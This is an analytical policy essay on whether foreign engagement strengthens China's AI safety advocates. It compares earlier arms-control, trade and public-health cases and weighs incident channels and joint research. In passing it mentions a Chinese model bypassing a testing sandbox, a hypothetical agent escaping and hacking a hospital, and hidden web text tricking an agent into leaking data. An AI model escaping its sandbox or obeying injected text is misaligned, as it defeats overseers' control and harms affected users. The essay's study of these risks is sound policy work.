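ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit. It alarmed Chinese scientists and also led Britain to hold the summit, so Chinese concern and foreign contact would have grown together even if neither had affected the other. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the six months to May 2024, many of them from 11 research groups. That period nearly coincides with the first six months after Bletchley, but a technical paper usually takes months to write, so some of this research must have begun before the summit.

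DeepSeek's release of its R1 model can't explain why CnAISDA was created, because Zeng had shown a slide with CnAISDA's Chinese name four months earlier. The release mostly strengthened the safety advocates' opponents, by convincing officials that AI could bring growth. But it could help the advocates over time, because, as Singer and colleagues pointed out, dangers from a Chinese model would worry the leadership more than dangers from American products that most Chinese people can't use.

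In 2026, Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks American companies were discussing. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). If he is right, better models will do more than foreign visitors to persuade Chinese officials that the risks are real.

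China's search for prestige explains the outward-facing results of engagement well. A former American official says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was at first unreceptive to the Biden administration's proposal for AI safety talks, but changed its mind when it realised that the world was looking to the two strongest countries for leadership and that it had little to lose by talking. A government seeking prestige would sign declarations, send delegates and launch an institute with an English name before it launched one with a budget, as China did.

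The prestige explanation only partly competes with the empowerment argument, though, because China could not have gained prestige from the summits if foreigners had not held them. The experts China sends can also want safer models even if the state wants status. CAICT's extension of its tests to frontier risks and Zhou's appointment suggest that Beijing wanted more than status, since both happened inside China, where they would impress few foreigners.

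The wish for domestic control explains most of China's binding AI rules. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese policymakers worry less about extinction than about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and unrest that could threaten the Party. He adds that Chinese companies expect runaway self-improvement to be a long way off because they lack computing power. China made its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots before the Bletchley summit, so foreigners' warnings there can't have caused them. The wish for control does not explain why a regulator would warn about AI that copies itself, or why state laboratories would test whether a model can help make dangerous chemicals. Those are also the areas where Chinese experts had the most contact with foreign colleagues.

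The strongest rival explanation for the events of 2026 is that officials were responding to security problems with AI at home. Early in the year OpenClaw, an AI agent, was briefly popular in China, even among people with no technical training. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden text on web pages could trick it into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's name, and the topic passed a million views on one social network. The danger was clear without foreign experts to explain it. In May three Chinese agencies issued their policy on agents. But TC260's plan for 2026 had already made agent safety one of six priorities, so the craze may have sped up work that officials already intended to do.

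Incidents in America added to the pressure. NDTV reports that officials in Beijing responded to Anthropic's Mythos model with new guidelines and the draft cybercrime law. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, co-wrote a paper that called the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". The duties China is now writing concern agents and cyberattacks, where there have been incidents. There is still no duty to test for biological weapons, a danger that foreign experts have raised since Bletchley but that has not yet caused a public disaster. Incidents therefore seem to have done more than contact with foreigners to produce rules, though that contact seems to have shaped China's institutions and vocabulary.

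The two may work together. Officials tend to seek expert advice after a shock, as Peter Haas argued in his work on expert networks, and by 2026 China had experts with tests, thresholds and draft texts ready, some adapted from foreign ones. Zhou's appointment fits this account, but it would also fit if he had learned nothing from abroad. The mandatory standard on agents should help show whether foreign contact mattered. If its drafters adopt thresholds or tests from the Shanghai laboratory's framework, foreign contact will have contributed to a binding rule for Chinese companies. If the standard covers only data leaks and faulty plugins, OpenClaw is enough to explain it.

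A worse incident, in a Chinese laboratory, might give the advocates much more influence in China but leave them with much less foreign contact. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks a major security incident is the one thing that could change Beijing's mind about releasing powerful models openly. According to the notes for her Trivium China Podcast interview, the government would then close itself off and not share what had happened, judging by its conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic.

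## Did outside contact strengthen reformers in earlier negotiations?

AI diplomacy with China is only three years old, too recent to show whether foreign contact gives Chinese experts lasting influence. Earlier negotiations over nuclear weapons, trade and disease lasted much longer, and historians know how they ended. In each case, reformers inside a closed government wanted a change that others resisted, and foreigners gave the reformers something they could use. Judging whether that help made a difference also means considering how their opponents responded and what else could explain the result.

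### China's arms control specialists

China had hardly any arms control specialists in 1980, when it joined the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that negotiates arms control treaties. In 1982 its foreign ministry set up a disarmament division with five officials. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a doctoral thesis that draws on many interviews in China, describes how a community of several hundred diplomats, officers, weapons scientists and academics grew over the next two decades. In 1997 the ministry turned the division into a full department of about 40 people, although it was cutting staff elsewhere.

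Americans trained many of China's first arms control specialists. Stanford University hosted more than 20 Chinese fellows between the early 1980s and 2000, and several of them founded arms control programmes when they went home. The US National Academy of Sciences began regular talks with Chinese scientists in 1988. Eight Chinese experts attended the first meeting and 28 attended the third, in 1992. The Chinese experts also met among themselves to prepare, and these meetings grew into a forum where experts from different agencies discussed policy with no foreigners present. This is the most encouraging precedent for CnAISDA, because a group that existed to talk to foreigners also came to help policy discussion within China.

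Medeiros nevertheless thought that the exchanges played only a supporting role and that China's own participation in the negotiations had by far the greatest influence. Every new proposal in Geneva required a Chinese response, so the ministries needed people who could write one. He worked at an American institute that ran some of the exchanges, so he had no obvious motive to play them down.

Garrett and Glaser (1995), in *Chinese perspectives on nuclear arms control*, gave more credit to discussions between Americans and Chinese. They thought these discussions influenced China's decisions to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and to support its permanent extension. Talks between scientists may have contributed. The American physicist Richard Garwin warned Chinese colleagues about the spread of nuclear weapons, and according to Medeiros his arguments apparently helped win over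 the institute that designs China's warheads. But China had a strong reason to join regardless of Garwin's arguments, because France had announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty.

### How China came to sign the test ban

The nuclear test ban of 1996 is better evidence, because China gave something up by signing it. China had carried out only 45 or 46 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, so a ban would preserve a large American and Russian advantage in data. China's diplomats generally favoured signing, while its weapons designers wanted time for more tests. Medeiros reports that the foreign ministry, the defence industry and the armed forces spent more than two years coordinating their competing interests. Even the secretive missile force took part in discussions of this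 kind for the first time.

Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, asked why China would accept such limits. He considered three ways in which taking part in international bodies can change officials' behaviour: they may copy other delegations (mimicking), seek approval and avoid disgrace (social influence), or change their minds (persuasion). He explained China's acceptance of the test ban mainly by social influence. Most developing countries wanted the treaty, and China, which presented itself as their champion, did not want to be blamed for blocking it.

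His explanation fits the empowerment argument less well than it may seem to. If leaders sign to avoid disgrace, the diplomats who tell them how other governments will react gain much more influence than the scientists who think testing is dangerous. One concession shows how hard it is to separate the effects of diplomatic pressure and scientific argument. China had demanded an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had proposed using to dig canals or release natural gas. American scientists told their Chinese colleagues how badly the Soviet Union's experiments with such explosions had gone. In June 1996 China dropped the demand, on condition that the parties could reconsider the exemption after ten years. The American argument may have made this easier for the designers to accept, but hardly any other government supported the exemption, so China would probably have had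 to give way anyway.

A simpler explanation is that China signed the treaty once it had finished its nuclear tests. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a March 1994 conversation between Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and Du Xiangwan, a vice-president of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Du was certain that China would sign, but only after a few more tests. The academy set off one of those tests that October while Hecker was visiting, without telling him. Hecker cites recent research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who counts seven Chinese tests between 1992 and 1996 and thinks they were essential to a new generation of smaller warheads.

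Both the designers' tests and the diplomats' treaty therefore went ahead. Foreign opinion did not stop the tests, but it may have helped stop the designers from asking for another series after 1996. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland working paper, instead attributes Chinese cooperation to the leaders' belief that other nuclear powers were moving towards China's ideas. They had some reason to believe this in 1996, since the other four recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the end of that January.

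### What the specialists could not change

By the end of the 1990s the Chinese government had lost much of its enthusiasm for arms control. The United States was planning defences against ballistic missiles, which Chinese officials feared would make their small nuclear force useless and protect Taiwan. Medeiros found that Chinese companies then increased their help to Pakistan's missile programme, in breach of earlier pledges. In January 1999 a large Chinese delegation took to Washington detailed proposals for a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear bombs, but China later blocked progress in Geneva, insisting that the United States also negotiate about weapons in space. China's arms control specialists had become more numerous and better trained, but they had not changed their leaders' view of what threatened China and could not stop the reversal.

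American scientists helped to prepare China's campaign against missile defence. Young Chinese physicists learned the technical arguments at summer schools organised by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that opposed such defences. In the mid-1990s Chinese nuclear and aerospace scientists pressed the foreign ministry to give missile defence more attention. The American scientists could reasonably call this a success, since they believed the defences would make nuclear war more likely, but the exchanges had also produced Chinese experts who were better at opposing US government policy. More recent research summarised by War on the Rocks found that Chinese strategists generally still see arms control "through a strongly realpolitik prism".

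### The exchanges between nuclear laboratories

The contact between weapons laboratories began with a friendship between Yang Fujia, a Chinese nuclear physicist, and Ray Nix, who later worked at Los Alamos. They belonged to the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Yang visited Los Alamos in 1978 and spent the next 16 years arranging visits in both directions. Zuoyue Wang, a historian who has studied these exchanges, asks how far they depended on private relationships within limits set by governments. Yang explained those limits to Hecker in 1994. He said a scientist could deal directly with the academy, but an official would have to approach the defence ministry's technology commission, and he warned Hecker against "mixing" the two.

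The Chinese wanted to know how to make nuclear weapons safer as well as better. In the early 1980s, staff at the test site asked a former head of Los Alamos for help with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. American officials refused because they thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. In 1994 Hecker proposed cooperation on basic science, safeguards for nuclear material and eventually the safety of weapons. Hu Side, the academy's new director, was keen, but officials in Washington worried about espionage and limited the programme to arms control and securing nuclear material.

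Within these limits the laboratories worked on verification technology, export controls, and methods for guarding and counting plutonium and enriched uranium. Their largest joint event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where Chinese officials saw how cameras, sensors and accounting systems could protect a nuclear site. The programme probably did more for China's civilian nuclear institutes than for Hu, who later told Hecker that only about 100 of his academy's 20,000 employees worked in these areas. The United States also benefited from earlier visits to Chinese weapons sites, where Americans gathered information on test tunnels that later helped it estimate the power of Chinese explosions, according to an account published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association.

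American politicians, rather than Hu's rivals in China, caused the programme to end. In late 1998, a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox expanded its investigation of two American satellite companies to include alleged spying at the weapons laboratories. Its report, made public in May 1999, accused China of stealing design information on advanced American warheads. According to the Arms Control Association, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that his country had "never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country". Congress then restricted foreigners' access to the laboratories, and China broke off contact with them.

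A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained classified information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. But the panel also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because they could be valuable for safety and non-proliferation. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, wrote that strict controls had governed the exchanges from the start and called their suspension a setback for arms control. He worked at one of the laboratories, so he was defending his own employer. His paper was also part of a critical review by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), *The Cox Committee Report*. Panofsky complained separately, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, that the committee had never weighed the losses against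 the benefits.

The accusations also hurt the Chinese scientists at home, where many people believed that the country's nuclear pioneers had copied American designs. Hecker heard from Chinese colleagues that even friends and relatives believed it, and that the government held a gala to give the scientists medals and repair their reputations. Nobody seems to have accused Hu of disloyalty for working with Americans.

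When Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, demanded a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both sides. The American official in charge could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration would sign, so the direct programme never resumed. Five years of contact had given Hu a reason to favour cooperation, but after one American report he needed public vindication before he could take part again.

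Some cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes continued, including the work that gave Hecker his best example of persuasion. When he raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues thought it unlikely and mostly a problem for other countries. Chinese diplomats in Geneva treated runaway AI in much the same way 20 years later. After several visits and workshops, Hecker's colleagues took nuclear terrorism seriously, and the two countries improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics. The Olympics gave China its own strong reason to act, and Hu himself had raised the subject early in 2004. The Americans' main contribution was probably a method for working out what terrorists might do and how to stop them.

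### Soviet scientists and the Pugwash meetings

Soviet scientists had talked to Western colleagues under even tighter control, meeting them at the Pugwash conferences from 1957. At a 1964 meeting in India, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Most of the Soviet participants found this strange, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin still told President Lyndon Johnson that defensive weapons were not the problem. Yet in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each of them to two small defensive systems.

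Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), an article in the journal issue that Peter Haas introduced, describes how American strategists and scientists developed this idea, persuaded their own government of it, and spread it to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) pays more attention to the Soviet scientists, including Mikhail Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who took the argument to their leaders. The scientists' opponents included the designers and officers who had built a missile defence around Moscow.

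Soviet leaders also had reasons to want a treaty that did not depend on scientists' advice. The Moscow system was expensive and did not work well, and after Congress funded an American system in 1969, they could expect to lose a race in defences. Scientists may have convinced them that a treaty was better than a larger Soviet programme, but the leaders' own interests would probably have pushed them towards a treaty eventually.

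The case for foreign influence is stronger for the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join, but President Ronald Reagan refused, and the Soviet armed forces wanted to resume testing. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, made an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In July 1986, American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, although Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors for decades. The instruments showed that a test ban could be monitored, and gave Gorbachev a further argument for extending the halt that August.

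But a private group could not get the United States to stop testing too, as the Soviet generals wanted. The Americans continued, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. Velikhov had enough influence to get the instruments installed and prolong the Soviet halt, but not enough to maintain it indefinitely without an American halt.

Gorbachev's rise clearly mattered, since Soviet scientists had known many of the same Americans under Leonid Brezhnev without achieving anything similar. That explains why Velikhov got a hearing, but not why Velikhov had a workable plan for foreign monitoring to offer. Evangelista adds that in centralised states, outsiders and their local allies find it hard to reach the people who decide, but if they convince the top leader, he can impose the policy on everyone else. In a more open system, more people can reach the leader, including those who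 want to block the policy.

### Zhu Rongji's offer

In the negotiations over WTO membership, the chief Chinese reformer was Premier Zhu Rongji, who wanted foreign competition to force state-owned companies and banks to become more efficient. His opponents included Wu Jichuan, the minister responsible for telecoms, who wanted to keep foreign owners out of the industry. Foreign demands helped Zhu because he could tell a reluctant ministry that China couldn't join unless the ministry made a concession. Putnam described this kind of bargaining, in which a leader negotiates with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time.

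Zhu went to Washington in April 1999 with a much better offer than the Americans had expected, including lower farm tariffs and foreign stakes in telecoms companies. President Bill Clinton turned it down on the advice of aides who feared Congress would reject the deal. Clinton's trade negotiators then published a detailed list of China's concessions, partly to show American businesses how much they stood to gain. Chinese ministries that had not agreed to all of these terms could now read them. Clinton tried to reopen the talks within days, but by then Zhu could no longer control who knew what he had offered.

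Zhu's critics in Beijing said he had given away too much and come home with nothing. Some compared the list to the Twenty-One Demands, Japan's 1915 ultimatum to China, as the American political scientist Joseph Fewsmith recounted later that year. In May American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, and China suspended the talks. The two governments reached an agreement in November. Its terms for foreign ownership in telecoms were slightly worse for the Americans than those Zhu had offered in April.

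President Jiang Zemin's support was decisive. He had his own reasons to back WTO membership, since growth had slowed after the Asian financial crisis and joining would help end the annual debate in the US Congress over Chinese trade. Premier Zhu Rongji had also begun to shrink state-owned industry before the final negotiations. Foreign demands therefore probably made China's opening deeper and harder to reverse, but they did not decide its direction. Foreign governments can also easily damage a reformer without meaning to. In April 1999, Clinton's advisers were thinking about Congress, and they gave Zhu's opponents grounds to attack him that they could not have obtained on their own.

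### Public health from SARS to Covid-19

Health officials had an unusually good opportunity to push for reform after SARS. In April 2003 the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing over the cover-up. Epidemiologists at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), founded in 2002 on the model of the American CDC, wanted faster and more honest reporting. In 2004 China introduced an online system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to Beijing, so that local officials could not hold the reports back.

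The American CDC sent advisers to Beijing, helped to train Chinese field epidemiologists and worked with Chinese laboratories on influenza. The results looked good in 2013, when a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in eastern China. Chinese scientists identified the virus and shared its genetic sequences with the world at the end of March, within weeks of when the first patients fell ill. SARS had probably done more than the Americans to convince Chinese leaders to change policy, but because of the training, they had people who could carry out the new policy.

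Both governments then let the relationship weaken. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the American CDC had cut its staff in China from about 47 to about 14 in three years. One of the posts it cut belonged to an adviser who had worked inside China CDC and trained its epidemiologists. It is impossible to know whether her presence would have made a difference, because the failure at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic was mainly political. Hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials and did not use the reporting system as intended, and the police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. China CDC's director, George Gao, reportedly learned of the outbreak from documents circulating online.

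Gao spoke to his American counterpart in the first days of January 2020. His agency could give technical advice but had no power over Wuhan's officials or the National Health Commission, which oversaw it. The United States offered to send experts, but China didn't admit any until February, when two Americans came as members of a World Health Organization mission. On 11 January a Shanghai scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, released the virus's genome through an Australian colleague without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

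Foreign contact had made Chinese epidemiologists more skilled but no more able to overrule a frightened official. These ties later became a liability, and scientists who had worked together for years had to defend knowing each other. American politicians attacked funding for virus research in Wuhan, and Chinese officials suggested that the US Army had brought the virus to the city.

### From these cases to AI

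These cases probably make foreign contact look more effective than it is. Historians are more likely to write about a scientist who changed a treaty than about one who attended conferences for 20 years and changed nothing. Suppose foreigners tried to help reformers in 50 disputes, and the reformers won 15 of them. If historians described 12 of the victories and only 3 of the 35 defeats, readers would see success in 80 per cent of the published cases when the true rate was 30 per cent. Reformers would have won some of those 15 disputes even without foreign help.

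Outside contact failed to strengthen reformers in the case of Soviet biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme in secret. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist with many Western contacts, had urged the leadership to use the new molecular biology for weapons, and his knowledge of foreign science had strengthened his position. The treaty had no inspections that might have exposed the expansion.

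Even the successes took place in conditions that differ from those of AI in several ways.

| Case | Money at stake | Time to a decision | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese test ban | Little | 16 years from joining the Geneva talks | Yes, except for very small explosions |
| Soviet missile defence | Mostly military spending | 8 years from the Pugwash paper | Yes, with satellites |
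| Chinese WTO entry | A great deal, with gains for exporters | 15 years from the first application | Mostly |
| Disease reporting after SARS | Little until an outbreak | About a year | Only after cases spread |
| Frontier AI | A great deal | No binding limit three years after Bletchley | Hardly at all for training |

The commercial value of AI makes restraint harder than it was for nuclear testing, which earned no one in China large profits. Medeiros found that American diplomacy changed China's nuclear exports much more than its missile exports, and the missile companies had customers they wanted to keep. Some aerospace exporters learned the international rules on missile sales to find out what they could still sell, and Chinese AI developers could study safety standards for the same purpose. Commercial interests helped Zhu because WTO membership offered Chinese exporters new markets, but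 a rule against releasing a dangerous model offers a developer much less to gain.

Another difference is that AI changes faster than nuclear weapons did. China's arms control specialists had well over a decade to learn their subject before the test ban, and the weapons changed little in that time. An AI specialist who spends two years agreeing on a safety test with foreign colleagues may find that the next models can evade it. But the disease reporting system shows that China can build institutions quickly after a shock if experts have a plan ready.

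Velikhov could show Gorbachev an instrument that would detect an American nuclear test, so he didn't have to ask anyone to trust the Americans. China's AI safety advocates have no equivalent. Researchers can test a model that a developer gives them, but no device outside a data centre can yet reveal what is being trained inside. An adviser who recommends an AI agreement therefore has to vouch for the foreign parties, and will share the blame if they cheat.

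Xi's power can help or hinder AI safety advocates. Zhu and the arms control diplomats had to bargain with ministries under Jiang Zemin, while Xi can overrule most of the people who might object to an AI rule. By Evangelista's reasoning, one successful conversation with him could achieve more than years of committee work. But Gorbachev sought out scientists with unconventional ideas, while Xi has made foreign contact harder for people like Hu. Hecker noticed that after 2013 his Chinese colleagues could rarely travel, so most of his workshops had to be in China. None of the AI safety advocates holds an office comparable to Zhu's. They would need a patron who does and who would accept the kind of risk Zhu took when he flew to Washington.

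## Which forms of engagement could help, and what could they cost?

Foreign governments largely decide which Chinese people take part when they choose what kind of contact to offer. A conference on AI risk attracts professors. An emergency line needs an official who learns quickly when something goes wrong in a Chinese laboratory, and an inspection needs the consent of the people who guard data centres. Foreign governments can't, however, provide China's safety advocates with a patron, as Jiang Zemin was for Zhu Rongji.

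| Form | Who gets a role in China | What it could leak or legitimise | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' meetings | Professors and former officials whom the Party allows to travel | Little technical knowledge; a claim that Beijing shares foreigners' worries | No Chinese rule or standard takes anything from the statements |
| Official dialogue | Diplomats and trade negotiators, sometimes with regulators | Each side's view of the other's progress; China's standing as America's equal | Sessions lapse, or officials spend them on chip controls |
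| Incident channel | The agency that collects developers' reports, probably the CAC | Unrepaired software flaws; an excuse for a deliberate attack | The press learns of an incident before the other government does |
| Joint technical research | Engineers in state laboratories and universities | Ways to draw out a model's hidden abilities | Engineers can't get permission to take part, or nobody uses the results |
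| Reciprocal limits with verification | Data-centre operators, security services and the engineers who design the checks | Details of chips and site security; a false reputation for compliance | One side refuses inspections or can't account for its chips |

### Meetings of scientists and of officials

Scientists' meetings require few resources, and participants can propose measures that no government is ready to accept. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes several examples from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In 2023, scientists at the dialogues called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Because this proposal sets a minimum share, an observer could tell whether a Chinese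 ministry had adopted even a weaker version. The scientists also called for "coordinated global action", which is harder to check because almost any later meeting could count.

Officials can make commitments, but they have less freedom to explore ideas. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that the most realistic goal for the new dialogue was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Other experts thought that discussing recent incidents and safety practices would be enough for a first meeting. The two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen did not clearly meet even this modest standard.

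Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who wants modest constraints on both countries' AI, said at a panel discussion that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on for now. He thinks America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He still thought a dialogue could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks. If he is right, a treaty is unlikely in the next few years, and the realistic choice is between better and worse versions of a dialogue and an incident channel.

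One way to improve official talks is to keep the chip dispute out of them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American negotiators left export controls out of their September proposal. This was a sensible precaution because the Chinese delegation had quickly turned to chips in Geneva, though Beijing can still raise the subject.

### How an incident channel would work

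If an AI agent being tested by a company in Hangzhou escaped and broke into a hospital's computers in Ohio, five things would have to happen before Washington heard of it through the channel. The company would have to tell the Chinese government, and officials there would then have to recognise the event as an AI incident, judge it serious enough to pass on, find staff who could explain it, and agree to release the details. If each step had an 80% chance of working (an invented figure), independently of the others, only about a third of such incidents would produce an alert (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

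AI incident reporting is weak in both countries. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Policy researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin argue in Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* that neither government now gets the information it would need. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities, although some states have passed such laws. The voluntary accord that leading American companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on reporting arrangements but has no regulatory powers.

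China's rules on cybersecurity incidents would cover the break-in at the hospital but perhaps not a harmless escape. Lee and Hedlin add that many of the Chinese experts with the most technical knowledge work in private research institutes. These institutes can't demand access to a company's most advanced models, read its internal logs, or make it change anything.

This makes the incident channel an unusually good case for the empowerment argument. A government can't warn another about an accident it hasn't heard of, so a working channel gives Beijing a practical reason to make companies report accidents and to employ people who understand the reports. China's arms control specialists gained influence in a similar way, because every proposal in Geneva needed a Chinese response. But the channel would help safety advocates only if their institutions got some of the work. If the CAC kept all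 of it, the channel would mainly strengthen the CAC, which also censors chatbots.

The second step needs a shared definition, which is where Gong Ke's advice in Hong Kong started. The American experts VOA interviewed had different events in mind. Triolo thought the likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, as well as deliberate attacks that use AI.

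The hospital break-in would probably qualify under all three descriptions. The Chinese model that bypassed a testing sandbox in Britain in August is harder to classify. It behaved unexpectedly during a test, so it seems to fit Sisson's first category, but it would not meet Chan's description if it did no serious harm, and Triolo's covers only intrusions in China or the United States. Because *anquan* is a broad term, a Chinese regulator might also regard a flood of forbidden political content as a serious AI incident. American officials would not want to receive such reports, let alone have to send Beijing similar ones. A definition based on what the system did, such as escaping its operators or entering a computer without permission, would avoid most of these problems.

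The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, as Triolo pointed out. The original American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, a phrase each government could interpret to suit itself. Staff will start to ignore the alerts if the threshold is too low, and will never hear about the near misses they could learn most from if it is too high. Several levels would probably work better than one. Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. Technical staff could handle an ordinary break-in, and the two sides could exchange a summary of near misses a few times a year.

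Those staff barely exist yet. Triolo thought the task would need dedicated people, either in the existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. According to Lee and Hedlin, the main American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of only $15 million. Britain's institute has almost $90 million, although British developers released only one notable model in 2025 and American developers released 59. In China, CnAISDA has the foreign contacts but apparently no staff of its own, while the national cybersecurity emergency team has staff but a much broader job. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the CAC write the reporting rules, technical bodies develop and validate the tests, and the NDRC study the effects on investment. This could give the advocates' laboratories an official task without taking one away from any ministry.

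The last step is the hardest for people who work with secrets. Triolo said the channel might remain useful in periods of high tension, but would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. A full account of the Ohio break-in would reveal which software flaw the agent had used, and the recipient could use it elsewhere. A first message could instead give the time, the kind of system affected, whether the agent was still running and what its operators were doing to stop it. Even this would help an American official decide whether a hospital had suffered an accident or a Chinese attack.

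A short message is also easy to fake. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, and a recipient who suspected this would ask for logs that the sender didn't want to share. I know of no published proposal that solves this neatly. The two governments would probably have to agree in advance on a small set of records that the sender must produce later.

 

The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists mistrust, competitive pressure and the absence of private companies as reasons to doubt that anyone would use the system. Even when a channel exists, one side may refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. For decades Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour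 with harmless messages. If the new channel has no regular tests and no named staff a year after the summit, it has probably failed, even if neither government admits it.

### Which technical topics can rivals share?

Joint research involves engineers, whom diplomats and professors can't replace, but it also raises the most concern about helping a competitor. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assessed four areas of research for four risks: advancing dangerous abilities everywhere, helping a rival catch up, exposing other national secrets, and giving a rival an opportunity to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

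They judged two areas less difficult, verification and shared protocols. Verification means methods for confirming claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. It mostly confirms what the owner already knows, so it rarely makes a model more capable. Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents, put existing knowledge into an agreed form. Their main danger is political, because governments and companies try to write standards that favour themselves.

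Cooperation on shared infrastructure and model evaluations seemed harder. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train a more powerful model. Evaluators need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use those techniques to improve its own. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, and some developers have since built the same instruction into their products. Bucknall and colleagues still thought that rivals could work together without much risk on testing for false or biased content, or on making tests more reliable.

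Bucknall and colleagues based their ranking on reasoning about each area, not on a count of past leaks, and they did not try to measure the benefits. The ranking also creates a problem for the argument that engagement strengthens Chinese safety advocates, because practical skill in drawing out hidden abilities, which those advocates most need from foreigners, is among the riskiest things to share. Sharing may sometimes be safer when the technique is simple. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its electronic locks for nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, partly because early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

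A topic that is safe to share may still interest only one side. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents, collected in April 2024, to identify shared interests. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know how each country described its priorities at home. They rated overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed in part but with important differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings or emphases. Two of them classified each case separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

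They found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and too little transparency for users, and on two approaches, using AI to improve safety and consulting a wide range of people. Overlap was moderate on dangerous abilities, evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It was no higher because the two countries treated these topics differently. One Chinese state-linked benchmark tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, while the test in the American documents was how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already do. Overlap was weak on privacy, legal liability and the disclosure of information, and the weak overlap on disclosure is discouraging for an incident channel.

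The documents predate China's first AI Safety Governance Framework, so they probably understate official Chinese concern about loss of control. Much of the American material came from a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. Anyone choosing topics for the 2026 dialogue would need to repeat the comparison.

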